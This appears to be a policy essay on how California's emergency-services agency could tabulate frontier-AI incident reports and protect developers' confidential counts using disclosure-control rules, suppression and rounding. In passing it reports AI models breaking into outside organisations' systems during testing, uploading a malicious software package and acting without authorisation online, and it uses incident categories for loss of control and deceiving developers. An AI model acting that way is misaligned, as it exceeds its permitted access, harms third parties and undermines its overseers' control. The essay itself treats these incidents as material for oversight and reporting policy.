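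A shared set of categories would make national figures easier to compare. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about its draft template for high-risk systems, mentions seeking to align the template with the Common Reporting Framework of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The framework is meant to let different authorities describe AI incidents in the same way. California could use such headings too, but its four required fields would leave many of them blank. Shared headings also could not recover events that a state's definition had excluded.

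### Reports, events and models

The count for the Hugging Face attack depends on whether the coder counts events, models, agents or actions. The attack was one event involving two models, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, or three, according to a Bloomberg report cited by KQED. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part, and Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions. Any of these counts could be useful, but adding one company's events to another's agents would give a meaningless total.

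Events are the best unit for a table about how often things go wrong, but the agency needs a rule for where one event ends and another begins. It could treat actions with the same cause as one event until the developer believes it has fixed the problem, and count any recurrence after that as a new event. If an agent deleted its logs in 40 sessions before anyone noticed, those deletions would count as one event, and any deletions after the attempted fix would count as a second. Cal OES could record the number of sessions separately as a measure of each event's size.

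Counting reports is simpler but less reliable, because developers may file several about one event. California allows amended reports. The EU requires an initial report, updates every four weeks until the provider resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident that takes ten weeks to resolve could produce four reports. The EU template also has no field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final, which act legal criticises. Providers may also put several similar incidents in one report, in which case counting reports would give too low a number of incidents.

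A permanent incident number would prevent most of these mistakes. Every amendment and update would use the original report's number, and its coding would replace the earlier coding. If new facts showed that an incident never qualified, Cal OES would remove it from the total and publish how many incidents it had removed.

Some events will involve two developers, for example if a criminal uses both companies' models in one attack. Each developer might have to report it, so staff should link the two reports and count one event in the statewide total. They would still record it against both developers internally, so the developers' separate counts would add up to more than the total. Counts by type can also exceed the total when an incident fits two types. If a model deceives its developer, escapes control and injures someone, Cal OES can either choose a main type or count the incident in both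 rows and warn readers not to add the rows together.

### Choosing a date

California's form asks for one date, but a long incident has several. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, and its agents exploited the software flaw between June and July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. If Cal OES had counted the case, it could have placed it in the second quarter based on the start or in the third based on the break-in, and its own review might have come even later.

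The statute requires the yearly report to go by date of review. For a table by quarter, the date the incident began is more useful, since a batch of reviews in December would otherwise look like a rise in incidents that month. But developers may discover incidents months late, and Cal OES would then have to revise quarters it had already published. It could label recent quarters as provisional and publish the average delay between an incident and its review.

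### Public reports and missing developers

Cal OES receives reports from developers and the public through the same confidential portal. The reporting section, as posted on Counsel Stack, makes reviewing the public's reports optional, so the total could rise from one year to the next only because staff reviewed more of them. A separate line for incidents that only the public reported would show how much of the rise came from those reports. Staff should first check each public report against the developers' filings, because an outsider and a developer may describe the same event very differently.

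Public reports can also raise a developer's incident count from zero to one. The higher count may be correct if the developer missed the incident or wrongly decided it didn't qualify. But an unconfirmed claim should carry less weight than a developer's own account, so Cal OES should count it only after asking the developer about it.

If a developer declares that it reports under a designated federal standard, its incidents may be absent from Cal OES's files, so the agency should code that developer as missing rather than as zero. For example, "six incidents, covering three of five developers" is more informative than "six incidents". If a developer has made no such declaration and filed no reports, Cal OES can't tell whether it had no incidents or failed to report them, because SB 53 does not require developers to confirm that they had none.

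### An invented data set

Suppose California widens its definition so that theft of model weights and loss of control count even when they injure nobody, perhaps as part of the expanded reporting that the Governor announced in November. Under the current definition, every loss-of-control incident in the example would have involved a death or injury. Five hypothetical developers, A to E, are subject to the new law and report to Cal OES.

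In the first year, Cal OES receives 19 filings. Developers sent 17 of them, including three amendments to earlier reports. Members of the public sent the other two, and both describe incidents that developers had already reported. Removing the duplicates leaves

19 − 3 − 2 = 14 incidents.

No incident involves more than one developer, and staff have assigned each one a single main type. None caused catastrophic harm, so the table omits the row for it.

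| Type of incident | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Deceiving the developer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All types | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 14 |

E's zeros mean that it had no incidents, which it confirmed when Cal OES asked. Only Cal OES can see the whole table. Each developer knows its own column, and the public sees only as much of the "Total" column as the agency decides to publish.

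## How a published total can expose one developer

An incident table counts events, but Cal OES has to protect developers. If all eight incidents in a row happened at one company, publishing the row discloses that company's private figure, even though eight may seem safely large.

Statisticians distinguish frequency tables, in which each contributor adds one to a cell, from magnitude tables, in which each contributor adds an amount. A census table of people by age is a frequency table, and a table of sales by industry is a magnitude table. According to *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of US federal agencies' shared guide to disclosure control, the agencies generally don't treat counts of businesses as sensitive, because so much about a business is already public. For example, the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the number of US companies' foreign affiliates by country without checking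 those counts for disclosure, according to another chapter, *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*.

Copying this practice for AI incidents would be a mistake. In the invented data, A adds 7 to the total, B adds 4, C adds 2, D adds 1 and E adds nothing. These are amounts, like sales, even though they are small whole numbers, so the rules for business totals apply. Even a true count of companies could be sensitive here, because people know that the big AI developers exist but not which of them had an incident.

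The Bureau's treatment of investment figures is a better model. If one company has several records in the same cell, staff add them together and test the cell company by company. *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for UK government statisticians, takes a similar approach to institutions. If everyone in a cell belongs to the same school or prison, the publisher must protect the institution as well as the people. For business surveys, the guidance applies the minimum number of contributors to groups of companies under common ownership. Two subsidiaries of one AI company should likewise count as one contributor.

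### Who reported, and what they reported

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a European manual, distinguishes identity disclosure from attribute disclosure. Identity disclosure means connecting a published record to the company behind it. Attribute disclosure means learning or closely estimating something about a company, such as how many incidents it had. Either can happen without the other. A reader may recognise an incident that the developer has already described in full, and learn nothing new. A published total of zero reveals that every developer had zero incidents, without linking a record to any of them.

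Linehan and Dineen give a hypothetical example in *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, from Ireland's statistics office. There are two uranium miners, and neither knows the other exists. If the office publishes a table showing that there are two uranium firms, each miner learns that it has a rival. If the office also publishes total uranium sales, each miner can subtract its own sales to find its rival's.

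Developers know who their rivals are, but not which of them reported incidents. A and B each had one weight-security incident, and no other developer had any. If Cal OES publishes the total of two, B can subtract its own incident and learn that another developer had one. B can't tell from the table whether it was A, C, D or E. But if B has also heard that A suddenly replaced its head of security, it can make a good guess that it was A.

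The formal rules don't account for this protection because they are based on the assumption that readers know who contributed to a cell. That assumption is sensible for mines in a small region. It can be too cautious for AI incidents, though a single news story can reveal who contributed.

### Threshold and dominance rules

In the formulas below, T is the total in a cell, x1 is the largest contribution, x2 is the second largest, and so on.

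The threshold rule is the simplest. A cell is unsafe if

number of contributors < n.

Hundepool and colleagues give 3 as the usual value of n, the minimum number of contributors, because with only two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. Weight security has only two contributors, so it fails. When applying the rule, Cal OES would have to count only the developers with incidents in each row. If it counted all five developers for every row, weight security would pass.

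Britain's Statistics of Trade Act 1947 forbids a publication from disclosing how many returns it draws on if there were fewer than five. California has no such rule for AI incidents. If it did, Cal OES could not report that four developers had incidents, and because there are only about five developers, it could hardly ever publish such a number.

A cell can have plenty of contributors and still mostly describe one of them. Under the dominance rule, also called the (n,k) rule, a cell is unsafe if its n largest contributors account for more than k percent of it:

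x1 + … + xn > (k/100) × T.

The UK guidance mentions (1,75) and (2,90) as examples, which limit the largest contributor to 75 percent of a total and the largest two to 90 percent. Developer A had 7 of the 14 incidents, or 50 percent, and A and B together had 11, or 79 percent, so the total passes both tests.

A rule based only on the largest contributor's share can miss an obvious risk. Hundepool and colleagues describe a cell with a total of 100,000 and two large contributors, at 50,000 and 49,000. The largest has only half the total, so the cell easily passes a (1,90) rule, which flags a cell only when one contributor accounts for more than 90 percent of the total. But the second-largest can subtract its own 49,000 from the total and conclude that the largest contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2 percent above the true figure.

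### The p-percent rule

The p-percent rule tests for this kind of subtraction directly. A cell is unsafe if

T − x1 − x2 < (p/100) × x1.

The left side is the total minus the two largest contributions, A's and B's. B can subtract its own figure from the total to find how many incidents A and the smaller developers had combined, but it doesn't know how many were A's. *Methods for Tabular Data* assumes that B can estimate the smaller developers' share only to within 100 percent, meaning anywhere from zero to twice the true figure. B's estimate of A's figure can then be off by at most the smaller developers' combined contribution. If that contribution is less than p percent of A's figure, B can estimate it too closely.

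With the invented total of 14, B subtracts its own 4:

14 − 4 = 10.

A therefore had at most 10 incidents. The true number is 7, so B's upper limit is too high by

(10 − 7) / 7 = 43 percent.

The UK guidance gives a typical range of 5 to 25 percent for p, so the total passes comfortably. Other readers can subtract even less from the total, unless they pool what they know.

| Who is trying to estimate A's figure | Incidents they can subtract | Upper limit for A | Error |
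|---|---|---|---|
| The public, or E | 0 | 14 | 100% |
| D | 1 | 13 | 86% |
| C | 2 | 12 | 71% |
| B | 4 | 10 | 43% |
| B and C together | 6 | 8 | 14% |
| B, C and D together | 7 | 7 | 0% |

Of the other developers, B can estimate A's count most closely because it has the most incidents of its own to subtract from the total. A is the most exposed developer because its count is the largest, so the incidents left over from other developers cause a smaller percentage error in the estimate. When A subtracts its own 7 incidents, for example, it gets an upper limit of 7 for B, which is 75 percent too high. A cell that protects the largest contributor from the second-largest therefore also protects the rest, provided nobody shares information.

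Applying the rule to each row gives the following results.

| Type of incident | T | x1 | x2 | T − x1 − x2 | As a share of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Loss of control | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Deceiving the developer | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| All types | 14 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 43% |

Only the weight security row fails at the usual values of p. Leaving out that row alone would not hide its value, because anyone could subtract the other rows from the total (14 − 8 − 4 = 2).

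Percentages are a crude measure for numbers this small. If a developer had three incidents, an estimate that is wrong by just one is off by 33 percent. When the largest contributor to a row had four or fewer incidents and p is 25 or less, the row passes the p-percent rule as long as someone outside the top two had at least one incident. The rule is then no stricter than a threshold of three contributors. A competitor that learns its rival had three or four thefts of model weights has learned most of what it could want to know, even if its estimate is imprecise by the rule's standard.

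### The pq rule

The p-percent rule assumes that readers know almost nothing about the smaller contributors. The pq rule lets the agency assume they know more. It supposes that readers could already estimate other contributors' figures to within q percent before the table came out. A cell is unsafe if

(q/100) × (T − x1 − x2) < (p/100) × x1.

When q is 100, this is the same as the p-percent rule. But suppose B follows its competitors closely and can estimate the combined count for C, D and E to within 50 percent. The true count is 3, so B's error is at most 1.5 incidents. With p at 25, the test becomes

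0.5 × 3 = 1.5 < 0.25 × 7 = 1.75,

and the total is now unsafe. B can place A's figure between 5.5 and 8.5, which means 6, 7 or 8 incidents.

The right value of q for AI developers is hard to choose. They hire from one another, use some of the same outside testers, and sometimes publish detailed accounts of their failures. An agency that set q at 100 would probably underestimate how much they know about one another.

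Statistical agencies may name the rule they use, but under both the American and British guidance they should keep the values of p, n and k secret. *Methods for Tabular Data* gives an example in which a reader works out from the rest of a table that a withheld total lies between 80 and 120. If the reader also knows that the agency protects withheld totals by exactly 20 percent on either side, the total must be 100. In an incident table, anyone who knew that the threshold was three could infer that a row withheld under it had only one or two contributors.

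### When a developer publishes its own figure

The total of 14 passes the p-percent rule only while the developers keep their own counts private. Suppose A announces that it had 7 incidents. C can subtract A's 7 and its own 2:

14 − 7 − 2 = 5.

B therefore had at most 5. The true figure is 4, so this upper bound is 25 percent too high, which only just passes with p at 25.

If B then publishes its 4, only three incidents remain. D subtracts its own:

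14 − 7 − 4 − 1 = 2.

D now knows that C had at most 2 incidents, and 2 is C's actual number. D can't be certain of that, because E might have had one or both of those incidents. But the p-percent rule uses the upper limit, so the remaining figures are unsafe at any value of p. A and B each chose to reveal only their own numbers, but together they exposed C without C's consent.

In their handbook, Hundepool and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which 99 of the 100 companies in a cell are listed on the stock market and have to publish their figures. Anyone can add up those 99 figures and subtract the sum from the total to find the remaining company's figure. They ask whether an agency should therefore treat every cell with fewer than 101 contributors as unsafe. That would be absurd for a national statistics office, which can't usually tell whose figures readers might pool. But Cal OES has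 only about five developers to watch, so before releasing a table it could read everything they had published.

### The disclosures of 2026

Developers published a good deal about their own incidents in 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems, and names two of the three models involved. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed.

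Meta confirmed one incident in August. A spokesperson blamed a mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The model was Muse Spark 1.1, according to an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor (*Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing*, 2026). On September 18, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Irregular was also involved in the Google and Anthropic tests.

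California's current definition probably excludes these break-ins. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify, and Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it had done, which makes the deception category hard to apply. But suppose a regulator with a broader definition had counted every break-in to an outside system during testing, and had published a 2026 total of 11 for Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A reader could subtract the three companies' disclosures:

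11 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 3.

OpenAI and xAI would account for the remaining three. OpenAI could subtract its own figure and learn xAI's exactly. The public knows that OpenAI had at least one, so it could conclude that xAI had at most two. This example subtracts real figures from an invented total of 11.

Uncertainty about what to count gives developers some protection. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs, because four runs attacked the same target. In a separate incident, Claude Mythos 5 acted without authorisation on the live internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported this incident from its own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A reader who includes it would subtract five incidents for Anthropic instead of four, leaving two for OpenAI and xAI.

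If a regulator explained its counting rules, it would remove much of this uncertainty. Researchers need those rules to interpret the total, but a competitor can also use them to work out exactly what to subtract from it.

Developers will also disclose some information after the table is published. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that when Meta confirmed its incident, it promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts. A regulator can't withdraw a total once people have copied it, so a table that was safe when published may expose a developer after a later disclosure.

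### Pooled knowledge and staff who move

Developers could also share their figures privately. If c companies work together to estimate the largest contribution, the p-percent rule removes all of their contributions as well. A cell is unsafe if

T − x1 − (x2 + … + x(c+1)) < (p/100) × x1.

If B and C work together, c is 2 and the left side is 14 − 7 − 4 − 2 = 1. One incident is about 14 percent of A's seven incidents, so the total passes if p is 10 and fails if p is 25.

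The Government Analysis Function considers the risk of separate businesses combining their information low enough to accept. That is reasonable for an industry with hundreds of firms, where many would have to collude to learn anything useful. With only five AI developers, two that shared their figures could work out A's to within one incident. B could also get C's incident records without collusion, by buying the company.

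Hundepool and colleagues consider a coalition less likely than a shared adviser, such as a financial adviser who works for several of the companies in a cell. Irregular was in a similar position in 2026, when it knew about incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its spokesperson told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July, about seven weeks before Google publicly confirmed its incidents. If a regulator had published a total in August, Irregular could have subtracted Google's three incidents from it, while most of Google's competitors could not. METR, which has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents and has already examined OpenAI's, could make similar subtractions.

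There is no sign that either organisation would misuse what it knows, and both rely on their clients' trust. But how well a table protects a developer depends on how much its best-informed reader already knows, so an agency should consider outside testers and investigators as well as competitors.

An employee who changes jobs can reveal a developer's figure just as a press release can. If someone who knows A's figure joins C, C can subtract 7 and 2 from the total. Unlike a press release, what the new employee remembers is hidden from Cal OES. This is another reason to test the table as though each developer already knew at least one competitor's figure.

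### Comparing two published figures

Differencing means recovering a hidden value by subtracting one published or known figure from another. Sometimes a reader can do this with just two tables and no inside knowledge. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of an agency that publishes an industry's turnover and then, in answer to an information request, releases the combined turnover of every business except one. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the missing company's turnover.

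State reports could produce the same result by accident. Suppose B declares that it will report under a federal standard instead of to California, but it still has to report to New York. New York publishes a total of 14 for all five developers, and California publishes 10 for the other four. Then

14 − 10 = 4,

and every reader knows B's exact count. Each total passes the p-percent rule when tested separately. California's own total would leave 1 incident outside the top two, or 14 percent of A's seven, which passes with p at 10.

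With real state totals, differences in timing and interpretation would make the subtraction less exact. An agency shouldn't rely on those differences, because it can't control what the other states do and researchers will be pressing all the states to count in the same way.

A single agency can also create this problem. Suppose D is the only one of the five that isn't a "large" frontier developer. If Cal OES publishes 14 incidents for all frontier developers and 13 for large ones, D must have had one. A legislator might ask for that breakdown without realising what it would reveal.

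Comparing totals from different years usually reveals less about any one developer, because every developer's count can change. A rise from 14 to 17 doesn't show whose count went up. The risk of exposure is greater when an agency publishes two totals for the same year. If California lowered its computing threshold and a sixth developer joined the pool, Cal OES might recalculate the previous year's total to include that developer and allow a fair comparison. A change from 14 to 16 would then mean that the new developer had two incidents that year.

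Ordinary corrections carry the same risk. Suppose a regulator published a count for the first quarter of 2026 in July and raised it by one in October. Readers who had seen Anthropic's September disclosure of a January incident would guess that the regulator had decided the incident qualified, which they would not have known before.

*Technical Notes*, an appendix to the US guide, deals with both situations. If an agency withholds a figure in preliminary data, it should withhold the same figure in the final version and then check for new disclosures. If it withheld either of two figures, it should also withhold the change between them. For example, if Cal OES withheld the first year's count of two weight-security incidents, then wrote the next year that the count had "risen by one to three", anyone could work out the withheld count by subtraction.

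Percentages and averages can also reveal totals. If five developers average 2.8 incidents each, the total is 14. Shares by type can reveal the total too, if readers have a rough idea of it. Rounded to whole percentages, the invented incidents are 57 percent loss of control, 29 percent deception and 14 percent weight security. The only total between 8 and 20 that produces all three percentages is 14. The UK guidance therefore treats a percentage or average as unsafe if it comes from an unsafe total that a reader could recover.

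### Details that identify an event

A single unusual detail can identify an incident even if readers can't calculate any developer's count. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A table with a row for attacks on software repositories, or a note that one incident affected 15 outside systems, would identify Anthropic.

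Identifying an incident that Anthropic has itself described does little harm unless the table reveals more about it. If other columns gave the regulator's view of the cause, or showed whether the developer's monitoring had failed, readers would learn what a confidential review had concluded about a company they could name. The UK guidance is stricter, at least for surveys of people. It advises against letting anyone identify a respondent, even by using details they already know. California's law protects trade secrets and security, not anonymity for its own sake, so Cal OES could reasonably be less strict about facts that a developer has published.

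Dates can be just as revealing. One of Anthropic's four incidents was in January 2026, the other three were in April or later, and Google's were in May. If a table showed one break-in from January to March, most informed readers would match it to Anthropic. A yearly table would at least group it with several others.

Summary statistics can describe a single incident without appearing to. According to the UK guidance, a maximum or minimum may belong to one contributor, and a median is either one actual value or calculated from two. If a regulator wrote that the largest incident involved about 700 agents, anyone who had followed the Hugging Face story would recognise OpenAI. Publishing "One developer accounted for half of all incidents" alongside a total of 14 gives A's exact count without naming the developer, and A's competitors may well be able to guess whose it is.

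### Zeros

In a small survey, a zero means only that nobody in the sample had a certain characteristic, so the Government Analysis Function doesn't normally consider zeros a risk in sample data. An incident table is meant to cover every developer, so a zero there applies to all of them. A zero is probably harmless when it is the total for a whole type of incident.

Readers can learn more from other zeros. Suppose a table divides the 14 incidents into 14 that involved internal use and none that didn't. Readers would learn that every incident at every developer involved internal use, without learning how many incidents each developer had. UK statisticians call this group attribute disclosure, because everyone in the group has the same characteristic and readers can learn it without identifying any member.

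The number of developers with no incidents can also reveal information about individual developers. If Cal OES reports that four of the five had at least one incident, E, which had none, can infer that all four competitors did. A, which had incidents, learns only that one of the other four had none.

After A and B published their figures, D knew that C and E had two incidents between them but not how many each had. E might then want to advertise its clean record, as many companies would, and it has more reason to publish than the others. If E announces that it had no incidents, D can work out that C had two, because a zero is as useful for subtraction as any other number.

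### Checking a draft table

An agency could test a draft in the following order. The checks require the full table of developers' counts, so staff with access to the confidential reports would have to run them.

1. Combine each company's reports, including those of its subsidiaries, and write its contribution beside every cell. Record how many developers had at least one incident in that cell.
2. Apply the threshold and p-percent rules to every cell, including totals and any cell that a reader could calculate from the others.
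3. Search developers' websites, securities filings, news reports and public incident monitors for figures that readers could subtract. Remove those figures from the cells and apply the rules again. Where a source is ambiguous, such as four incidents or seven runs, try each interpretation.
4. Repeat the p-percent test for every pair of developers. Then do the same for any tester, investigator or adviser known to have worked for several of them.
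5. Assume that each developer in turn announces its count the day after publication, including any count of zero. Note which announcements would expose another developer.
6. Compare the draft with earlier reports, corrected figures, answers to legislators and the tables of other states. For each pair, list the developers that one figure covers and the other doesn't. If there is only one, subtract.
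7. Recalculate totals from any percentages, averages and statements about change. Look for maximums, minimums and medians that describe one or two incidents.
8. Give the draft, without the confidential data, to someone who follows AI news closely. Ask which incidents they recognise and what the table has told them that they didn't already know.
9. For each problem, record whether a reader would learn who reported, what they reported, or both, and how close any estimate would be. Keep the record confidential and use it to check the next year's draft.

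## Protecting the table and what protection costs with five developers

In the invented table, only the row with two weight-security incidents fails the usual tests. Protecting it requires withholding more than that one number, because readers could calculate the 2 from the rest of the table.

Hundepool and colleagues sort the methods for protecting a table into two groups. An agency can withhold cells or merge categories, which removes detail but leaves every published number correct. It can also keep the cells and round the numbers or add random noise, which introduces small errors.

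### Suppression

Suppression means withholding a number from the table. Cal OES would replace the 2 with a symbol, such as the "c" that British statisticians use. It would also have to hide a second number so that nobody could recover the 2 by subtraction, which statisticians call complementary suppression. Hiding the 4 for deception would lose the least information, and the Government Analysis Function suggests keeping the total value of the hidden cells as small as possible. Readers would still see the total of 14 and the 8 for loss of control, so they could work out that the two hidden rows add up to 6, as if the table had combined them into a single "other" row.

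Since readers can calculate the 6, Cal OES has to test it like any published number. A had 3 of those incidents, B had 2 and C had 1. Subtracting the two largest contributions leaves 1, which is 33 percent of A's 3, so the combined figure passes at the usual values of p. Bockrath and Yorgason (2026), of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), give a shortcut in *Noise Infusion at BEA* for checking whether one hidden cell is large enough to protect another. The shortcut assumes that the largest contributor to the unsafe cell contributed nothing to the other. With five developers this will often be false, as it is for A here, so Cal OES should test the hidden rows together.

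The blanks protect A and B fairly well. B knows that it had one incident of each hidden type, which leaves four for everyone else. Anywhere from none to all of those four could be weight-security incidents.

Suppression removes much more information once the table has columns. If Cal OES split the same 14 incidents by half-year, it would have to withhold the numbers in parentheses below.

| Type of incident | January–June | July–December | Year |
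|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | (1) | (1) | (2) |
| Loss of control | (3) | (5) | 8 |
| Deceiving the developer | (2) | (2) | (4) |
| All types | 6 | 8 | 14 |

Only five of these twelve numbers are unsafe to begin with: the three for weight security and the two half-year figures for deception, each of which came from two developers. Hiding the yearly 4 protects the yearly 2, as before. But if readers could see the 3 for loss of control in the first half-year, they could subtract it from the total of 6 and learn that there were three other incidents. A had two of those and B had one, so B could work out A's figure. The 3 therefore has to be hidden, and so does the 5, because 8 − 5 = 3.

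Eight of the twelve numbers are blank. A different pattern of blanks could keep one more number, but only by removing the yearly figure of 14 or the yearly figure of 8. For household surveys, the Government Analysis Function suggests that producers consider withholding a table if more than 60 percent of it is blank, and this one is 67 percent blank. Cal OES would do better to drop the half-year columns for individual types and publish the four remaining numbers in a sentence.

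BEA has had the same trouble with far more companies. Bockrath and Yorgason report that in its tables of new foreign investment in the United States, about 14 percent of the spending figures were unsafe, but BEA had to withhold 45 to 50 percent. For employment, 4 percent were unsafe and about 25 percent were missing. BEA therefore withheld roughly two to five safe numbers for each unsafe one. Choosing which numbers to withhold also took a lot of staff time, and the mix of automated and manual work sometimes produced errors.

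The blanks also move from year to year as different cells fail, which ruins trends. Bockrath and Yorgason give the example of a cell with a 70 percent chance of publication in each release. If the years are independent, the chance of an unbroken five-year series is

0.7^5 = 0.17, or 17 percent.

Suppression also does not protect against readers who already know some of the underlying figures. If B and C shared their figures for the two hidden rows with each other, they could subtract 2 and 1 from 6 and learn that A had exactly 3.

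### Merging categories, pooling years and waiting

Coarsening means publishing less detail. Cal OES could merge weight security and deception into one row and publish 6 for it, next to 8 for loss of control. Suppression left the same numbers, but merging lets the agency choose the rows before it sees the data and use them every year, so the series has no gaps.

Merging hides information even in years when it would have been safe to publish. If four developers had thefts of model weights next year, readers still couldn't see the number. The merged row also combines two different problems, outsiders stealing weights and models deceiving developers. If its count rose from 6 to 9, a security researcher couldn't tell which problem had grown.

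Cal OES could instead merge weight security with loss of control, making 10, and keep deception separate at 4. This also passes the p-percent rule, because A had 5 of the 10 incidents and B had 3, and the remaining 2 equal 40 percent of A's figure. But the agency can't publish both versions, because readers could subtract the 8 in one and the 4 in the other from the total of 14 and again find the 2 weight security incidents. It should ask researchers which version they need before the first report, because changing later could expose the earlier figures.

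Pooling several years can bring a rare type of incident back into the table. Suppose the total rises to 22 in the second year, including three weight-security incidents, two at A and one at C. That row is unsafe in both years. Over the two years together, A had 3, B had 1 and C had 1:

5 − 3 − 1 = 1, or 33 percent of A's 3.

Cal OES could therefore publish "five weight-security incidents in two years", but readers would learn about incidents later. With a report every January, they would learn of a theft in the first January after 24 months instead of 12, or after 36 if three years were pooled. By then the developer has probably replaced the model and fixed the security hole. Readers also couldn't tell whether two incidents happened in the first year and three in the second, or all five in the first.

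The agency must not let pooled periods overlap in a way that reveals a single year's figure. If it published a figure for the first two years and later one for the first three, anyone could subtract to get the third year. Separate two-year blocks avoid this.

A simpler idea is to publish the same table later. B could still use subtraction to estimate A's count as closely after two years as after one, but delay reduces the harm because old counts are less useful to competitors and old vulnerabilities are less useful to attackers. Waiting also lets the agency see what developers have announced about themselves before it decides whether a total is safe. The argument for delay is reasonable for a few months but weak for years, at least for plain counts.

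Ranges are another form of coarsening. In bands of five, the invented table would show 0–4 for weight security, 5–9 for loss of control, 0–4 for deception and 10–14 overall. Readers could still see that loss of control was the most common type. The rise from 14 to 22 would appear as a move from 10–14 to 20–24, so they would know that the increase was between 6 and 14. The protection is uneven, however. B's upper limit for A is based on the top of the band, which here equals the exact total of 14, so the limit is still 14 − 4 = 10.

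### Rounding

Ordinary rounding replaces each number with the nearest multiple of a base, often 3 or 5. With base 5, the weight-security count of 2 becomes 0. Anyone who knows the rule can tell that a published 0 means 0, 1 or 2, so A, which had one incident, learns that the others together had at most one. sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, an online chapter of the European handbook, advises against ordinary rounding for confidentiality because readers can often undo it.

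Random rounding makes this harder. It moves each number at random to one of the two neighbouring multiples, with probabilities that favour the nearer one and make the average error zero. For example, 14 is four-fifths of the way from 10 to 15, so it has an 80 percent chance of becoming 15 and a 20 percent chance of becoming 10.

Controlled rounding also moves numbers to neighbouring multiples, but it makes the rows add up to the total. In the version sdcTools describes, software picks, from the possible tables, the one that changes the true numbers least.

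| Type of incident | True count | Random rounding, base 5 | Controlled rounding, base 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 2 | 0 (60%) or 5 (40%) | 0 |
| Loss of control | 8 | 10 (60%) or 5 (40%) | 10 |
| Deceiving the developer | 4 | 5 (80%) or 0 (20%) | 5 |
| All types | 14 | 15 (80%) or 10 (20%) | 15 |

Random rounding treats each number separately, so it could produce rows of 0, 5 and 5 under a total of 15. Readers would need a note explaining why the rows add up to 10.

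Rounding can protect a developer's count where suppression fails. If random rounding changes the total to 15, the true total could be anything from 11 to 19. B can subtract its own 4 incidents and conclude that A had at most 15, whereas the exact total gave a limit of 10. Even if B, C and D pooled their 7 incidents, they would know only that A and E together had between 4 and 12. With the exact total, they could conclude that A had at most 7, which is its true count.

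Controlled rounding is slightly weaker in a table this small. A reader who knew that the software always chose the closest table could rule out a true weight-security count of 4, leaving 0 to 3. The Government Analysis Function still prefers controlled rounding for tables of counts, and sdcTools describes it as generally the most effective method for them, but their advice is probably about much larger tables.

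Small numbers lose most of their meaning when rounded. Two thefts of model weights appear as 0, which a legislator could easily take to mean that there were none. Random rounding also distorts the trend. The first year's 14 becomes 10 or 15 and the second year's 22 becomes 20 or 25, so the true rise of 8 can appear as 5, 10 or 15.

| Published rise | How it can happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
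| 5 | 15 to 20 | 48% |
| 10 | 10 to 20, or 15 to 25 | 44% |
| 15 | 10 to 25 | 8% |

The published figures would most likely show a rise from 15 to 20, or 33 percent, when the true rise was 57 percent. An analyst who saw a published increase of 5 could not tell whether the true change was large or almost zero.

A base of 3 distorts the figures less. The 14 becomes 12 or 15, the 22 becomes 21 or 24, and the rise appears as 6, 9 or 12. The protection is also weaker, because a published 15 would mean a true count of 13 to 17, and B's upper limit for A would fall from 15 to 13.

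### Noise designed for larger tables

The cell key method also makes small random changes, but it changes the same group of records in the same way every time. The Australian Bureau of Statistics developed it for its 2006 census. sdcTools explains the steps, which Cal OES could adapt as follows:

1. Give each incident a permanent random number between 0 and 1.
2. For each cell, add up the numbers of the incidents in it and keep only the part after the decimal point. This is the cell key.
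3. Look up the cell key and the true count in a confidential table that gives the change to make.

sdcTools includes a small made-up lookup table that changes a count by at most one. If the true count is 2, a key above 0.8 adds one and any other key leaves it alone. For counts of 3 or more, a key of up to 0.3 subtracts one and a key above 0.7 adds one. With invented keys, the incident table might come out like this:

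| Type of incident | True count | Cell key | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 2 | 0.90 | 3 |
| Loss of control | 8 | 0.40 | 8 |
| Deceiving the developer | 4 | 0.35 | 4 |
| All types | 14 | 0.65 | 14 |

The published rows add up to 15 rather than 14, a mismatch that is allowed as part of the protection. Because the keys are permanent, a reader who requests the same cell in ten different tables gets the same value each time and can't average out the errors.

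This works for censuses because they usually aim to hide one person, who adds one to a count. Here the method has to hide A, which added seven. If readers know that a published 14 could be anything from 13 to 15, B's upper limit for A's count rises only from 10 to 11. The lookup table could allow bigger changes, but then the method would lose its main advantage of leaving most numbers almost unchanged.

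BEA tested a method for company data that multiplies each company's figure by its own random factor. Suppose the factors change A's count by +10 percent, B's by −8, C's by +5 and D's by −12:

7.70 + 3.68 + 2.10 + 0.88 = 14.36.

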